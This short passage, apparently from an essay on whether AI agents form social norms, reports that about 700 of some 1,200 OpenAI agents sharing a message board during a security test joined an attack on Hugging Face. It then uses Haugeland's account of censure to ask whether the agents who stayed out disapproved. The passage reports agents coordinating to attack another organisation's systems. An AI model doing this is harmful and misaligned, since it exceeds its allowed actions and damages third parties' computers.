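Moltbook's agents mostly didn't engage with what the others said, but agents can also coordinate to do something people condemn. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that some 1,200 OpenAI agents had shared a message board during a security test in July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

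The other 500 or so agents did not join. Some may have been busy or never read the relevant messages, so their absence alone doesn't show that any of them disapproved. In Haugeland's account, a shared habit becomes a norm when the animals censure those who stray from it. A norm against attacking other people's computers would have required some agents to object to what the 700 were doing, and the 700 to expect those objections.
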